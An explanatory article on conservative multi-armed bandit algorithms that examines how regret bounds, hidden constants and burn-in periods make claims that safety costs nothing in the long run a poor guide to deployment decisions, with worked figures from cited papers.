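# When "safety costs nothing in the long run" misleads decisions about deployment

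## What does it mean for safety to cost nothing in the long run?

A system that learns by trial and error has to try options that may turn out worse than the one already in use. Safe learning methods limit how much the system may lose while it tries them. Many theorems about these methods show that the limit does little or no harm to performance once the system has run for long enough. How long that takes, and how much the system loses before then, depend on quantities that the phrase "safety costs nothing in the long run" leaves out.

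*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a little money from every click on its landing page. Its engineers have refined the page over years, but the manager suspects that some other version would earn more. The only way to find out is to show visitors other versions, some of which will earn less. Zonlex needs the cash for its daily operations, so it can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Standard learning algorithms don't account for that limit, and experiment most at the start, when they have the least information.

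This is a multi-armed bandit problem. In each round the learner picks one of several options, called "arms", and sees only that arm's reward. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the difficulty as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far and exploring others that might give higher rewards later. The horizon, T, is the number of rounds over which the results count.

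Regret measures how well the learner does. It is the total reward lost, compared with always making the best allowed choice. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(t) is the average reward of the arm that the learner picks in round t, then

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

In their simulations, Wu and colleagues gave the existing option an average reward of 0.5, the best alternative 0.6 and three poor alternatives 0.4 each. Each round therefore adds 0.1 to regret if the company uses the existing option and 0.2 if it uses a poor alternative. A company that never experiments keeps adding 0.1 every round, so its regret reaches 1,000 after 10,000 rounds.

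The existing page is the baseline, the trusted policy that a new learner may replace. Zonlex's limit then becomes a conservative constraint, which requires the learner's total reward after every round to be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned by then. The allowed loss, α, is 0.1 here, and a smaller α is stricter. After 100 rounds the baseline would have earned 50, so the learner must have earned at least 45. Because the allowance is a percentage of the baseline's total, it grows with time. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) criticises conservative bandits for this, since in the worst case the constraint permits a loss proportional to αT over T rounds.

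### How to read a rate

Theorems about learners usually give a rate, which describes how regret grows with the horizon T, rather than a number. The usual notation is O(√T), read "order root T", which means that for some constant C, regret is at most C√T once T is large enough. The notation is the same whether C is 2 or 2 million. A wavy line over the O means that the formula also leaves out logarithmic factors.

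A rate of √T counts as good because the average regret per round is then C√T/T = C/√T, which falls towards zero. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this average. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average never falls, and Wu and colleagues describe such a learner as failing to learn.

Leaving out the constants lets theorists compare methods without settling the details of each problem, but it also makes rates a poor guide to practice. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, meaning the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^2.25. How low that exponent can go has been a central question in its field for more than fifty years. Yet Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, expects no change in practical computing, because the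 result describes how operation counts grow as tables get ever larger.

Fixed amounts drop out of a rate just as constant factors do. A regret of √T + 10,000 is still O(√T), since the 10,000 becomes small by comparison when T is large enough:

| Rounds (T) | √T | Fixed cost | Fixed cost as a multiple of √T | Average total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.01 |
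| 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.000011 |

Suppose ordinary learning causes a loss of √T over T rounds, and safety adds a loss of 10,000. Safety then increases the total loss by a tenth at 10 billion rounds, but makes it eleven times as large at 1 million. A web page with 1,000 visitors a day takes just under three years to reach 1 million rounds and about 274 years to reach 100 million.

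### Three claims that share a name

Suppose an unconstrained learner has regret C√T. At least three different statements about its safe counterpart are called "no cost" or something similar.

One is that safety adds a fixed amount. The safe learner's regret is C√T + A, where the additive cost A does not grow with the horizon. Its average per round is

(C√T + A)/T = C/√T + A/T.

The A/T part shrinks faster than the rest, so the ratio of safe to ordinary regret, 1 + A/(C√T), falls towards 1. Wu and colleagues proved a result of roughly this form, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm called Conservative UCB. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) proves another for problems in which the learner shows a person two options and finds out only which one the person prefers. Developers fine-tune language models on the same kind of feedback. The additive term in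 the paper's bound does not depend on T, but it has α² in the denominator, so halving the allowed loss quadruples the term. The paper concludes that over long horizons the regret added by safety is "negligible compared with the cost of learning itself". In its simulations of 10,000 rounds, the two safe learners had 1.39 and 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained versions. Both findings can be true, since 10,000 rounds may not be long enough for the theorem's conclusion to apply.

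The statement can also mean that the rate is unchanged while the factor in front of it is larger. The safe learner's regret is then M·C√T for some M above 1, and its average per round is

M·C√T/T = M·C/√T.

This average falls to zero too, and both learners' regret is O(√T) in big-O notation. But the safe learner has M times the regret at every horizon, and the extra regret, (M − 1)·C√T, keeps growing. The safe learner needs M²T rounds to bring its average loss down to the level the unconstrained learner reaches in T rounds, so if M is 3, it needs nine times as much experience.

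Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, make this kind of claim about an agent that explores an environment before anyone has given it a goal, so that it can later plan for any goal. They count the episodes of exploration the agent needs, where an episode is a run of several steps after which the environment resets. By this count, their safe algorithms match the best unconstrained ones "up to some constant factors". In the simplest version of their theorem, where only the exploration has to be safe, the main factor is 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the cost limit and the cost of the safest policy that exists, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.1 makes the factor 100. If the agent must also meet a different limit when it later plans, a second factor of the same kind applies, and two gaps of 0.1 multiply the bound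 by 10,000. These are upper bounds, and the agent may need far fewer episodes. The factors count as constant because they do not depend on how accurate the final policy has to be. This is a reasonable convention in theory, but whoever runs the agent may still have to pay for many more episodes.

The weakest of the claims is that the safe learner's performance matches in the limit, with no speed given. Formally,

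R(T)/T = g(T), where g(T) → 0,

and nothing more is known about g. Both 1/√T and 1/log₁₀(T) qualify. At 10 billion rounds they give an average loss of 0.00001 and 0.1 respectively, and in the slower case the total loss is 1 billion and still rising. A learner could even choose the worst arm in each of its first trillion rounds and satisfy the claim, provided that it did well afterwards. So a statement about the limit alone is compatible with any behaviour at all over any finite period. *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms* (2020) describes a practical version of the problem: in modern applications the number of options is often comparable to the horizon or larger, and many existing algorithms then run out of rounds before they finish their initial exploration.

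### Horizons to compare with a deadline

When the extra cost is a fixed amount A, the crossover horizon is the number of rounds T at which A equals the ordinary cost of learning, C√T. Solving for T gives T = (A/C)², which is 100 million rounds for the table's values of A = 10,000 and C = 1. Doubling the fixed cost therefore quadruples the crossover horizon.

A company with a working baseline may care more about the break-even horizon, after which the safe learner has earned more in total than the baseline alone would have. In the Zonlex example, the baseline loses 0.1 a round. If we assume that the formulas give the actual regret, the unconstrained learner breaks even when √T = 0.1T, at 100 rounds, and the safe one when √T + 10,000 = 0.1T, at about 103,000 rounds. That is a thousand times later but still long before the crossover at 100 million, so a safe learner can be well worth having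 even while safety accounts for by far the largest part of its regret. Both horizons are later when the possible improvement is smaller. If the best alternative beats the baseline by only 0.01, they become 10,000 and about 1.1 million rounds. Small improvements are slow to find even without a safety constraint. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a learner cannot identify the best action if the horizon is very short compared with 1/Δ², where Δ is now the difference in reward between the actions.

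At short horizons a bound may also be vacuous, meaning true but weaker than what is already known. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, nobody can lose more than T in T rounds. The first row of the table limits the loss to 10,010, though it cannot exceed 100, and the second row is vacuous too. The conservative constraint also guarantees Zonlex an average of at least 0.45 a round, against 0.6 for the best page, so regret cannot exceed 0.15T. The formula √T + 10,000 improves on that only after about 68,000 rounds.

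Burn-in is the initial period before a guarantee becomes useful or a learner performs well. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it more narrowly as the smallest amount of experience an algorithm needs before it operates at the optimal rate. The paper compares earlier algorithms for environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. All are "asymptotically optimal", which means optimal as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The proof of optimality applies only after about S³AH³ episodes for UCBVI and S⁶A⁴H²⁷ for UCB-Adv. In a toy environment with ten states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, those figures are 10 million and 10³⁷. At a billion episodes a second, 10³⁷ episodes would take more than 10²⁰ years. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*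 (2023) also reports long burn-in times for earlier optimal algorithms in problems without episodes.

Some of this delay may come from the proofs rather than the learners. Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in, apart from logarithmic factors, for a modified version of an existing algorithm, and their main innovation was a new way of analysing it. They also note that such algorithms often perform much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest. A theorem with a long burn-in doesn't establish how the learner performs before the burn-in ends, so someone with a deadline has to find out another way, usually by experiment.

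### Why the difference matters for the alignment tax

The alignment tax is any additional cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, of making it act as people intend), compared with not doing so. Its size affects whether companies adopt alignment methods. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can move to a rival whose system is less aligned but works better for them. A theorem that safety costs nothing in the long run would be welcome in such a market, though how welcome depends on which of the three claims it supports.

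A fixed cost becomes small per use if the system is used enough. A developer who expects to replace a model within months therefore needs to know the size of the fixed cost and the number of uses before replacement, and the rate omits both. If safety instead raises the cost of each use by a fixed percentage, that percentage does not shrink with volume. Total costs of cT and 1.1cT have the same rate, O(T), so comparing rates would miss the kind of 10% difference that Leike thinks could lose a company its customers. And if the only proven result is a match in the limit, the developer has no figure to compare with a competitor's price on any date.

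## How does a learner that must stay close to a baseline work, and what does it pay?

Zonlex's 10% limit rules out ordinary bandit algorithms but still allows some simple, cautious plans. The company could show new pages to a tenth of its visitors, so that revenue would fall by only about 10% even if those visitors earned it nothing. But when two pages earn almost the same, telling them apart this way can take a very long time, and the company has to decide when to give up. Alternatively, since Zonlex plans five years ahead, it could run the old page for four and a half years, earning 90% of five years' revenue, and then try anything for the last six months. That plan is safe but leaves hardly any time to profit from a better page. Wu and colleagues looked for a learner that alternates between building up revenue with the old page and exploring new ones.

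### Saving before exploring

They call the savings the budget. Let K be the number of alternatives, μ0 the baseline's average reward and n the horizon (T in the formulas above). After t rounds, the budget is what the learner has earned on average minus what the constraint requires:

Z(t) = [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t)] − (1 − α)·μ0·t.

The constraint holds as long as the budget, Z(t), never falls below zero. In the paper's simulations, μ0 is 0.5 and α is 0.1, so the required total reward rises by 0.45 a round. A round with the baseline therefore adds 0.05 to the budget, a round with the best alternative adds 0.15, and a round with a poor alternative subtracts 0.05. At the start, the learner can count only on the baseline to increase the budget, by αμ0 a round. This amount is small if the limit is strict or the baseline's reward is low, and the budget then grows slowly.

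BudgetFirst is the simplest way to use the budget. It relies on a known bound for UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB's regret stays below R_worst, which is of order √(Kn·log(log(n)/δ)). BudgetFirst plays the baseline until the budget reaches R_worst, then switches permanently to UCB. Each baseline round adds αμ0 to the budget, so this takes about R_worst/(αμ0) rounds. If a better option exists, each of those rounds adds regret, so the worst-case total regret is also of order R_worst/(αμ0).

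The penalty for safety therefore multiplies the regret by 1/(αμ0), which is 20 in the simulations. A longer horizon doesn't reduce this factor, because the wait grows along with R_worst as n increases. If the constant omitted from the formula for R_worst is 1, then at 10,000 rounds R_worst is about 676 and the wait is about 13,500 rounds, so BudgetFirst would finish the experiment without trying any alternative.

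### A check before every trial

Conservative UCB, the paper's main algorithm, starts exploring as soon as it can make one trial and still stay close enough to the baseline. It modifies UCB, which keeps a range of plausible values for each arm's true average reward. After m plays of an arm, the range is the average of those m rewards plus or minus √(ψ(m)/m). The function ψ grows slowly and is chosen to make the ranges wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true average lies within its range in every round. UCB always plays the arm whose range has the highest upper end. Either that arm is good, or playing it narrows its range until another arm's upper end is higher.

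Conservative UCB adds a check to each round:

1. It works out the range for every alternative, with a lower end of at least 0. The baseline's average is known, so both ends of its range are μ0.
2. It finds the candidate, which is the arm that UCB would play.
3. It computes a pessimistic version of the budget. This credits every past play, and the candidate's next play, with only the lower end of the arm's range, and subtracts the requirement (1 − α)·μ0·t.
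4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which adds αμ0 to the budget.

In the simulations, the first candidate is an arm that the learner has never tried. Its lower end is 0, so a trial would use up 0.45 of budget. The learner needs nine baseline rounds to save that much, so the first trial comes in round 10. The learner can tell very little about an arm from one reward, because the theory allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the arms' averages differ by at most 0.2. The arm's lower end therefore stays at 0. With the version of ψ that Wu and colleagues recommend and δ = 1/10,000, a poor arm's lower end rises above 0 only after about 108 plays and the best arm's after about 48, assuming that the observed averages match the true ones. Until then, each trial has to wait for nine more baseline rounds. Playing a poor arm actually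 uses up only 0.05 of budget, and playing the best arm adds to it, so most of the waiting at this stage guards against losses that the learner can't yet rule out.

Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, avoid some of this caution by checking the budget against the rewards the learner has actually received, so it falls back on the baseline less often. This also answers an objection from a reviewer for ICML, the conference that published *Conservative Bandits*, who pointed out that a manager who needs cash should limit the loss of money received. Conservative UCB instead limits the loss of average reward, which leaves out the luck of each round.

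The learner could also fall back on the arm whose confidence interval has the highest lower end, instead of the baseline. This is at least as safe and loses less. Wu and colleagues recommend it in practice but analysed the simpler rule, because the improvement is at most a constant factor and so leaves the rate unchanged.

### Why the fallbacks run out

Wu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has regret of

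O(√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0)), where L = ψ(n).

The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the regret added by the safety constraint. If the company does not know its baseline's average reward, the learner can estimate it along the way, and regret still grows at the same rate.

The proof comes down to showing that the learner falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times. Consider the last time it does so, and let N0 be the number of earlier baseline rounds. The pessimistic budget was negative at that moment, so the income from the baseline had not covered the deficits that the alternatives had run up:

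αμ0·N0 < 1 + S1 + S2 + … + SK.

Here S_i is arm i's deficit in the pessimistic accounts. After m plays it is at most

[(1 − α)μ0 − μ_i]·m + √(L·m),

where μ_i is the arm's average reward. The part in brackets is the true shortfall per play against the requirement, and the square root is the allowance for error.

The deficit is bounded for both kinds of arm. Write Δ_i for the gap between arm i and the best arm. UCB stops choosing a poor arm after about 4L/Δ_i² plays, because by then the arm's upper confidence bound has fallen below the best arm's average. UCB may play an arm forever if it earns more than the requirement, but the bracket for that arm is negative. The arm's gains grow in proportion to m while the allowance for error grows only like √m, so its deficit peaks and then shrinks. The deficits therefore sum to at most order KL divided by the relevant gaps, and dividing that sum by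 αμ0 gives a bound on N0. Each baseline round loses Δ0, the gap between the baseline and the best arm. Multiplying the bound on N0 by Δ0 cancels the gaps in the worst case, so the total loss from baseline rounds is of order KL/(αμ0).

The theorem's limit on the regret added by the safety constraint grows slowly with the horizon n, because L contains n. The ICML reviewer found the theorem easy to misread as a regret limit that never grows with the horizon. For a fixed δ and the better version of ψ, L grows only like log log n, which is nearly constant. But researchers usually set δ = 1/n, and then, as Du and colleagues note, the added regret grows like log n. Their own algorithm's added regret is independent of the horizon.

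The regret that safety adds also stays fixed only if α does. If Zonlex could lose only a fixed sum over the five years, rather than a fixed percentage, α would shrink in proportion to 1/n and the company could explore only a fixed amount however long it waited, a case Wu and colleagues call "trivially hard". In the intermediate case where α is 1/√n, safety adds regret of order √n in the worst case, the same order as the regret from learning itself.

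To find the crossover horizon, set the two terms equal:

√(nKL) = KL/(αμ0), so n = KL/(αμ0)².

In the simulations, K is 4, L is about 18 and αμ0 is 0.05, so the crossover comes at about 29,000 rounds. The crossover is inversely proportional to the square of the allowed loss α, so reducing α from 10% to 1% moves it to 2.9 million rounds. These figures are for the case where both constants hidden by the big-O formula are 1. In the proof, the ordinary term has a factor of 2 and the safety term has a factor of 12. Including these factors multiplies the crossover by (12/2)² = 36, to just over a million rounds for a 10% limit.

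### The bound at 10,000 rounds

Wu and colleagues also give a more detailed bound with all its constants, which makes it possible to calculate what the theorem implies for their own test case. The regret is at most the sum of three parts:

- for each alternative that is worse than the best arm, 4L/Δ_i + Δ_i;
- 2(K + 1)Δ0/(αμ0);
- 6L/(αμ0) times the sum, over all K alternatives, of Δ0/max{Δ_i, Δ0 − Δ_i}.

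The first part comes from ordinary learning, and the other two come from the safety requirement. The test case uses the averages from the paper's simulations, with α = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 1/n. So Δ0 is 0.1, the best alternative has a gap of 0, and the three poor ones have gaps of 0.2.

L comes first. Wu and colleagues offer two versions of ψ. The tighter one, with ζ = K/δ = 40,000 and natural logarithms, is

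ψ(s) = log(log ζ) + log(2e²ζ) + [ζ(1 + log ζ)/((ζ − 1)·log ζ)]·log(log(1 + s)).

At s = 10,000 the three terms are 2.36, 13.29 and 2.43, so L is 18.08. The simpler version, 2·log(Ks³/δ), gives 76.46.

The term for ordinary learning is 3 × (4L/0.2 + 0.2) = 60L + 0.6. Safety adds a fixed term, 2 × 5 × 0.1/0.05 = 20, and a term that grows with L. To calculate the second, we add 0.1/0.1 = 1 for the best alternative and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for each of the three poor ones, which makes 2.5. Multiplying this by 6L/0.05 = 120L gives 300L.

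| | Tighter ψ | Simpler ψ |
|---|---|---|
| L | 18.08 | 76.46 |
| Ordinary learning: 60L + 0.6 | 1,085 | 4,588 |
| Safety: 300L + 20 | 5,444 | 22,957 |
| Whole bound: 360L + 20.6 | 6,529 | 27,545 |
| Never exploring: 0.1 × 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even with the tighter function, the bound is six and a half times the regret of never exploring. It is also vacuous, because a learner that picked a poor arm in every round would have a regret of 2,000, and the constraint alone keeps a safe learner's regret below 1,500. The safety part of the bound, 5,444, corresponds to 54,440 baseline rounds at 0.1 each, but the experiment lasts only 10,000 rounds. The part for ordinary learning, 1,085, also exceeds the regret of never exploring, so safety isn't the only reason the bound is so large.

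The comparison becomes more favorable to the safe learner at longer horizons, because never exploring loses another 0.1 every round while the bound barely grows. With δ held at 1/10,000, the two are equal when 360L + 20.6 = 0.1n, which happens at about 66,000 rounds, when L is 18.28. With the simpler function, they are equal at about 352,000 rounds. These are the earliest points at which the theorem guarantees that the safe learner has broken even, but it may do so much sooner in practice.

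Whether such dates are too late depends on the business. With 1,000 visitors a day, 10,000 rounds take ten days and 66,000 take a little over nine weeks. Over five years, Zonlex would have about 1.8 million visitors. Never exploring would lose 182,500 over that period, while the theorem limits the loss to about 6,700, which guarantees more than 96% of the possible improvement. That is an excellent guarantee for a manager who can wait five years, but the theorem is of no use to one who must decide by the end of the month.

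In the detailed bound, both main terms are multiples of L, 60L for learning and 300L for safety, so the limit on the loss from safety stays about five times the limit on the loss from learning at every horizon. In the big-O version, the learning term eventually overtakes the safety term because the learning term, √(nKL), covers the worst possible set of arms for each horizon, with gaps that get smaller as n grows. For a company whose pages have fixed averages, the loss from safety becomes small per visitor, but this bound doesn't show that it becomes small compared with the loss from learning.

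Much of the 5,444 comes from rounding up in the proof, where Wu and colleagues replace several smaller expressions with a larger one to get a single formula for all arms. One step earlier, each poor arm's deficit is at most 273 and the best alternative's is at most 30. The total, 851 with the extra 1, allows for about 17,000 baseline rounds, or a loss of about 1,700. This moves the guaranteed break-even point from 66,000 rounds to about 28,000 without any change to the algorithm. Such rounding doesn't affect the rate, but a reader who uses the published constants to estimate the loss would be wrong by a factor of three from this alone.

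### What the lower bound settles

An upper bound can be loose, so theorists look for a matching lower bound, a regret that no algorithm can avoid. Wu and colleagues proved that for every algorithm that satisfies the constraint on average, there is some set of alternatives for which its expected regret is at least

max{ K/((16e + 8)·αμ0), √(Kn)/√(16e + 8) },

where e is about 2.718. The result holds for horizons that are not too short, from 52 rounds in the test case. Apart from the logarithmic factor L, it has the same form as the upper bound, and on this basis they call Conservative UCB near-optimal in the worst case.

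Intuitively, the first term arises because the constraint limits how much the learner can explore. To tell whether an arm is better or worse than the baseline by Δ, a learner must try it at least 1/(4Δ²) times. If all K alternatives are worse by Δ, trying each of them that often loses K/(4Δ) in total. The constraint allows a total loss of αμ0n against the baseline, so the learner can't explore enough to detect differences much smaller than K/(4αμ0n). It may therefore miss an alternative that is better by about that much, forgoing around K/(4αμ0) in reward over n rounds.

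This extra regret comes from the limited feedback. If Zonlex could see what every page would have earned from each visitor, it could keep its loss against the old page to a constant with almost no extra regret against the best page. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) showed that if a learner sees only the reward of the arm it plays, and its worst-case regret against one favoured arm is at most B, then its worst-case regret against some other arm is at least of order nK/B. Setting B to the permitted loss, αμ0n, gives K/(αμ0) again.

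In the test case, the safety term of the lower bound is 4/((16e + 8) × 0.05) = 1.55 and the ordinary term is 200/7.18 = 27.9. The lower bound is the larger of the two, about 28. The upper bound of 6,529 is 234 times as large. This ratio somewhat understates the gap, because the lower bound is for the hardest set of alternatives for a baseline of 0.5, while the upper bound is for one particular set. With the proof's constants, the upper bound for the hardest set is about 19,000, almost 700 times the lower bound.

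The theorems establish even less about how much loss the safety constraint adds. The ordinary term, 27.9, also applies to an unconstrained learner, and at 10,000 rounds the safety term is larger only if α is below about 0.56%. When α is 10%, the lower bound is therefore compatible with safety adding no loss, while the upper bound is compatible with safety adding more than the whole experiment could lose. Because the two bounds match in rate, they prove how the added loss changes with K or α in the worst case and over long enough horizons, but they don't establish how large it is.

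Lattimore's paper has a similar gap. He describes the possible trade-offs between arms "exactly up to constant factors", and the constants are 8 on one side and 252 on the other. He explains that careful tuning could reduce the 252, but the proof would become much longer and he would expect the algorithm to perform worse, because constants that make a proof work also end up in the algorithm and make it more cautious than necessary.

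### Rewards without fixed averages

So far every arm has had a fixed average reward. In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent who knows the learner's strategy can set each alternative's reward anywhere between 0 and 1 and change it every round. The opponent cannot predict the learner's random choices, and the baseline still gives a fixed reward of μ0.

Wu and colleagues' method for this case takes any standard adversarial algorithm whose regret after t rounds stays, with high probability, below a known limit R̂(t). It follows that algorithm's choice whenever its savings would cover a reward of zero, and otherwise plays the baseline. The regret is then at most t0 + R̂(n), where t0 is the last round in which

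αμ0·t ≤ R̂(t) + μ0.

R̂(t) grows roughly like c√t for some constant c, so the income αμ0·t overtakes it at about t = c²/(αμ0)². The safety constraint therefore adds regret of order KL²/(αμ0)², where L is again a logarithmic factor. In the test case, the factor of 20 becomes 400. Halving the allowed loss quadruples the added regret instead of doubling it.

With constants, the bound on the added loss is 49·K·log K/(αμ0)² times the square of log(4n²/δ). For K = 4, αμ0 = 0.05, n = 10,000 and δ = 1/10,000, that comes to about 91 million, in a problem where nobody can lose more than 10,000. Wu and colleagues left open whether the bound is higher than the one for fixed averages because of a poor algorithm, a loose proof or a harder problem. One difference is that a learner facing fixed averages can permanently drop a bad arm, while an adversary can make a bad arm good later. *Three Worlds for the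 Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the expected loss against the baseline to order log T and regret against an adversary to about √T, provided that the baseline itself sometimes uses every arm.

### The simulations

The bounds leave a wide range for how much regret the constraint adds, so most of the information about it has to come from experiments. Wu and colleagues ran two sets of simulations on the test case, with about 4,000 runs behind each point. In the first, they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1. Conservative UCB's regret rose above that of ordinary UCB as the limit became stricter. Not knowing the baseline's average made only a small difference. At α = 1, where the constraint has no effect, the version that knew the baseline's average had lower regret than ordinary UCB, which has to learn that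 average. BudgetFirst spent a long time building its budget before it tried anything new.

In the second set of experiments, they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the horizon up to 100,000 rounds. They concluded that Conservative UCB is "eventually nearly as good as UCB, despite the constraint". Their charts show regret divided by the number of rounds, on a scale marked from 0 to 0.1, where 0.1 is the regret per round from never exploring. The theoretical bound at 10,000 rounds would be 0.65, far above the top of the chart. But dividing by the number of rounds makes any fixed amount of extra regret from the safety constraint look smaller as the horizon grows, so the curves can get closer while the company's total extra loss stays the same.

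The simulations cover only one set of averages, so they can't show how the regret added by the safety constraint varies from problem to problem. A related experiment suggests that a safe learner can be worth having long before a theorem guarantees it. In one of the 10,000-round simulations by Deb and colleagues, playing only the baseline led to 3.5 times as much regret as using the safe learner. They had first tuned some of the algorithms' multipliers in trial runs, so the result applies to a tuned learner, not one that uses the constants from a proof.

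Wu and colleagues also compared their algorithm with Lattimore's Unbalanced MOSS, which has to satisfy the constraint only in the last round and takes a separate regret target for each arm. In the test case at 10,000 rounds, the targets were about 143 against the baseline and 280 against every other arm, while a 10% limit permits a loss of 500 against the baseline. The algorithm's theorem guarantees only that regret is at most 252 times each target, or about 36,000 against the baseline, so Zonlex could not rely on the proof alone to stay within its limit, even at the end. Unbalanced MOSS nevertheless performed very well in expected regret.

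It achieved this because it was free to explore early. With a limit on the last round only, a learner can run up losses at the start, find the better arms sooner and make up the losses with higher rewards later. Conservative UCB has to build up a surplus before it can learn anything, and every round it spends doing so delays the improvement. The worst-case theory does not capture this difference, because Wu and colleagues' lower bound uses only the total after the last round. Relaxing the constraint in all the earlier rounds therefore cannot improve the worst-case guarantee beyond logarithmic and constant factors. In practice, they write, enforcing the constraint in every round "will generally lead to significantly worse results". Zonlex has to accept those results because it needs cash every day. A company with a credit line might be able to meet the limit once a year instead, but it would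 have to run simulations to find out how much it would gain.

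## How large is the cost over the horizons that people run?

The safety term in Conservative UCB's regret bound grows slowly with the horizon. Later algorithms removed that growth, so safety adds a fixed amount to their regret bounds however long the learner runs. Whether this helps a company depends on how large that amount is. For ordinary settings, the formulas allow for millions or billions of rounds with the baseline. The experiments in the same papers lasted between 10,000 and 1 million rounds, and the safe learners usually did far better than the formulas would predict.

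### A fixed cost of 470 million rounds

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) studies a problem in which each option is described by d features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner has to find the weights. Zonlex, for example, might describe a page by its length, its layout and how well it suits the visitor's location. What the learner finds out from one page then carries over to others, including pages it has never shown.

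The CLUCB algorithm keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the results so far. In each round it picks the option that looks best under the most favorable plausible weights. It plays that option only if the total reward would still satisfy the conservative constraint under the least favorable plausible weights. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

As with Conservative UCB, the proof looks at the last round in which the learner falls back on the baseline. Suppose that by then it has played the baseline n times and explored m times. The proof arrives at

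αr·n ≤ −(Δ + αr)·m + 8d(B√λ + σ)·√m·log(2mD²/(λδ)).

Here r is the lowest average reward that the baseline earns in any round, and Δ is the smallest gap between the baseline and the best option. B and D limit the size of the weights and of the features, σ measures the noise, λ is a setting of the estimation method, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term on the right falls in proportion to m, while the second rises only a little faster than √m. Their sum therefore has a maximum, and n can't exceed the limit that this maximum sets. Working it out gives

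n ≤ 1 + [114d²(B√λ + σ)²/(αr(Δ + αr))] · [log(64d(B√λ + σ)D/(√(λδ)·(Δ + αr)))]².

The horizon T doesn't appear, so the cost is constant in the sense that theorists use. (The theorem as printed omits the division by αr, although the proof bounds αr·n. With the values below, the omission makes the limit 20 times too small.)

In the paper's simulation, d is 4, σ and λ are 1, and δ is 0.001. Suppose that B and D are also 1, the baseline earns 0.5 a round, α is 0.1, and nobody knows how much better the best option is, so Δ is 0. The first bracket is then about 2.9 million and the logarithm is 12.7, which gives a limit of about 470 million baseline rounds. If the company knew that the baseline was at least 0.1 worse than the best option, the limit would fall to about 131 million. Setting B and D to 1 understates the limit for the simulation, which drew its weights and features from a distribution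 that typically gives vectors about twice as long.

The simulation had 100 options, with the tenth-best as the baseline, and ran for 40,000 rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 runs. At first CLUCB played only the baseline, so its regret per round stayed constant. It then began to explore, and its regret per round started to converge to that of the unconstrained algorithm. This happened sooner when α was larger. Under the theorem, the first phase and all later fallbacks could together last more than 11,000 times as long as the whole experiment.

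Part of the discrepancy comes from simplifications in the proof. Solving one of its earlier inequalities numerically, before the last few steps round it up, gives a limit of about 23 million rounds instead of 470 million. That removes a factor of 20 and leaves a factor of almost 600. The rest arises because the proof has to cover every possible set of options, with estimation errors that all hurt the learner.

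The simulation also showed that a safe learner can do better at first. In the earliest rounds, CLUCB's regret per round was much lower than the unconstrained algorithm's, because CLUCB was still playing a decent baseline while the unconstrained algorithm was trying some very poor options. The unconstrained algorithm also broke the constraint in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. A company that stopped the comparison early enough would find that the safe learner had earned more. The safe learner's extra regret appears later, when the unconstrained one has finished its worst experiments and the safe one still has most of its exploring to do.

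### Being safe and certifying it

Before each trial, a safe learner has to establish from the data so far that the constraint will very probably still hold afterwards. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that this requirement accounts for most of the loss. They describe CLUCB and Conservative UCB as "often over-conservative", because both play the baseline for a very long time before they explore much.

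The evidence comes from comparing ordinary UCB, Conservative UCB and an "oracle" version of Conservative UCB on the same bandit problem. The oracle version still had to learn which arm was best, but before each trial it could use the true averages to check whether the constraint would hold. It had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while Conservative UCB had much more. Most of Conservative UCB's extra regret therefore came from having to certify that it was safe, and only the small difference between the oracle version and ordinary UCB came from being safe.

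The Zonlex example has the same split. The learner waits nine rounds before an early trial of a poor page. Only one of those rounds is needed for safety, and the rest are needed because of what the learner doesn't know.

The constraint itself reduces reward only slightly here, because the allowance keeps growing while a good learner's losses accumulate more and more slowly. If the baseline earns 0.6 a round and α is 5%, the learner is allowed to be 30 behind the baseline after 1,000 rounds and 30,000 behind after a million. Ordinary UCB is most likely to exceed such an allowance near the start, so a learner with perfect information would need to hold back only briefly.

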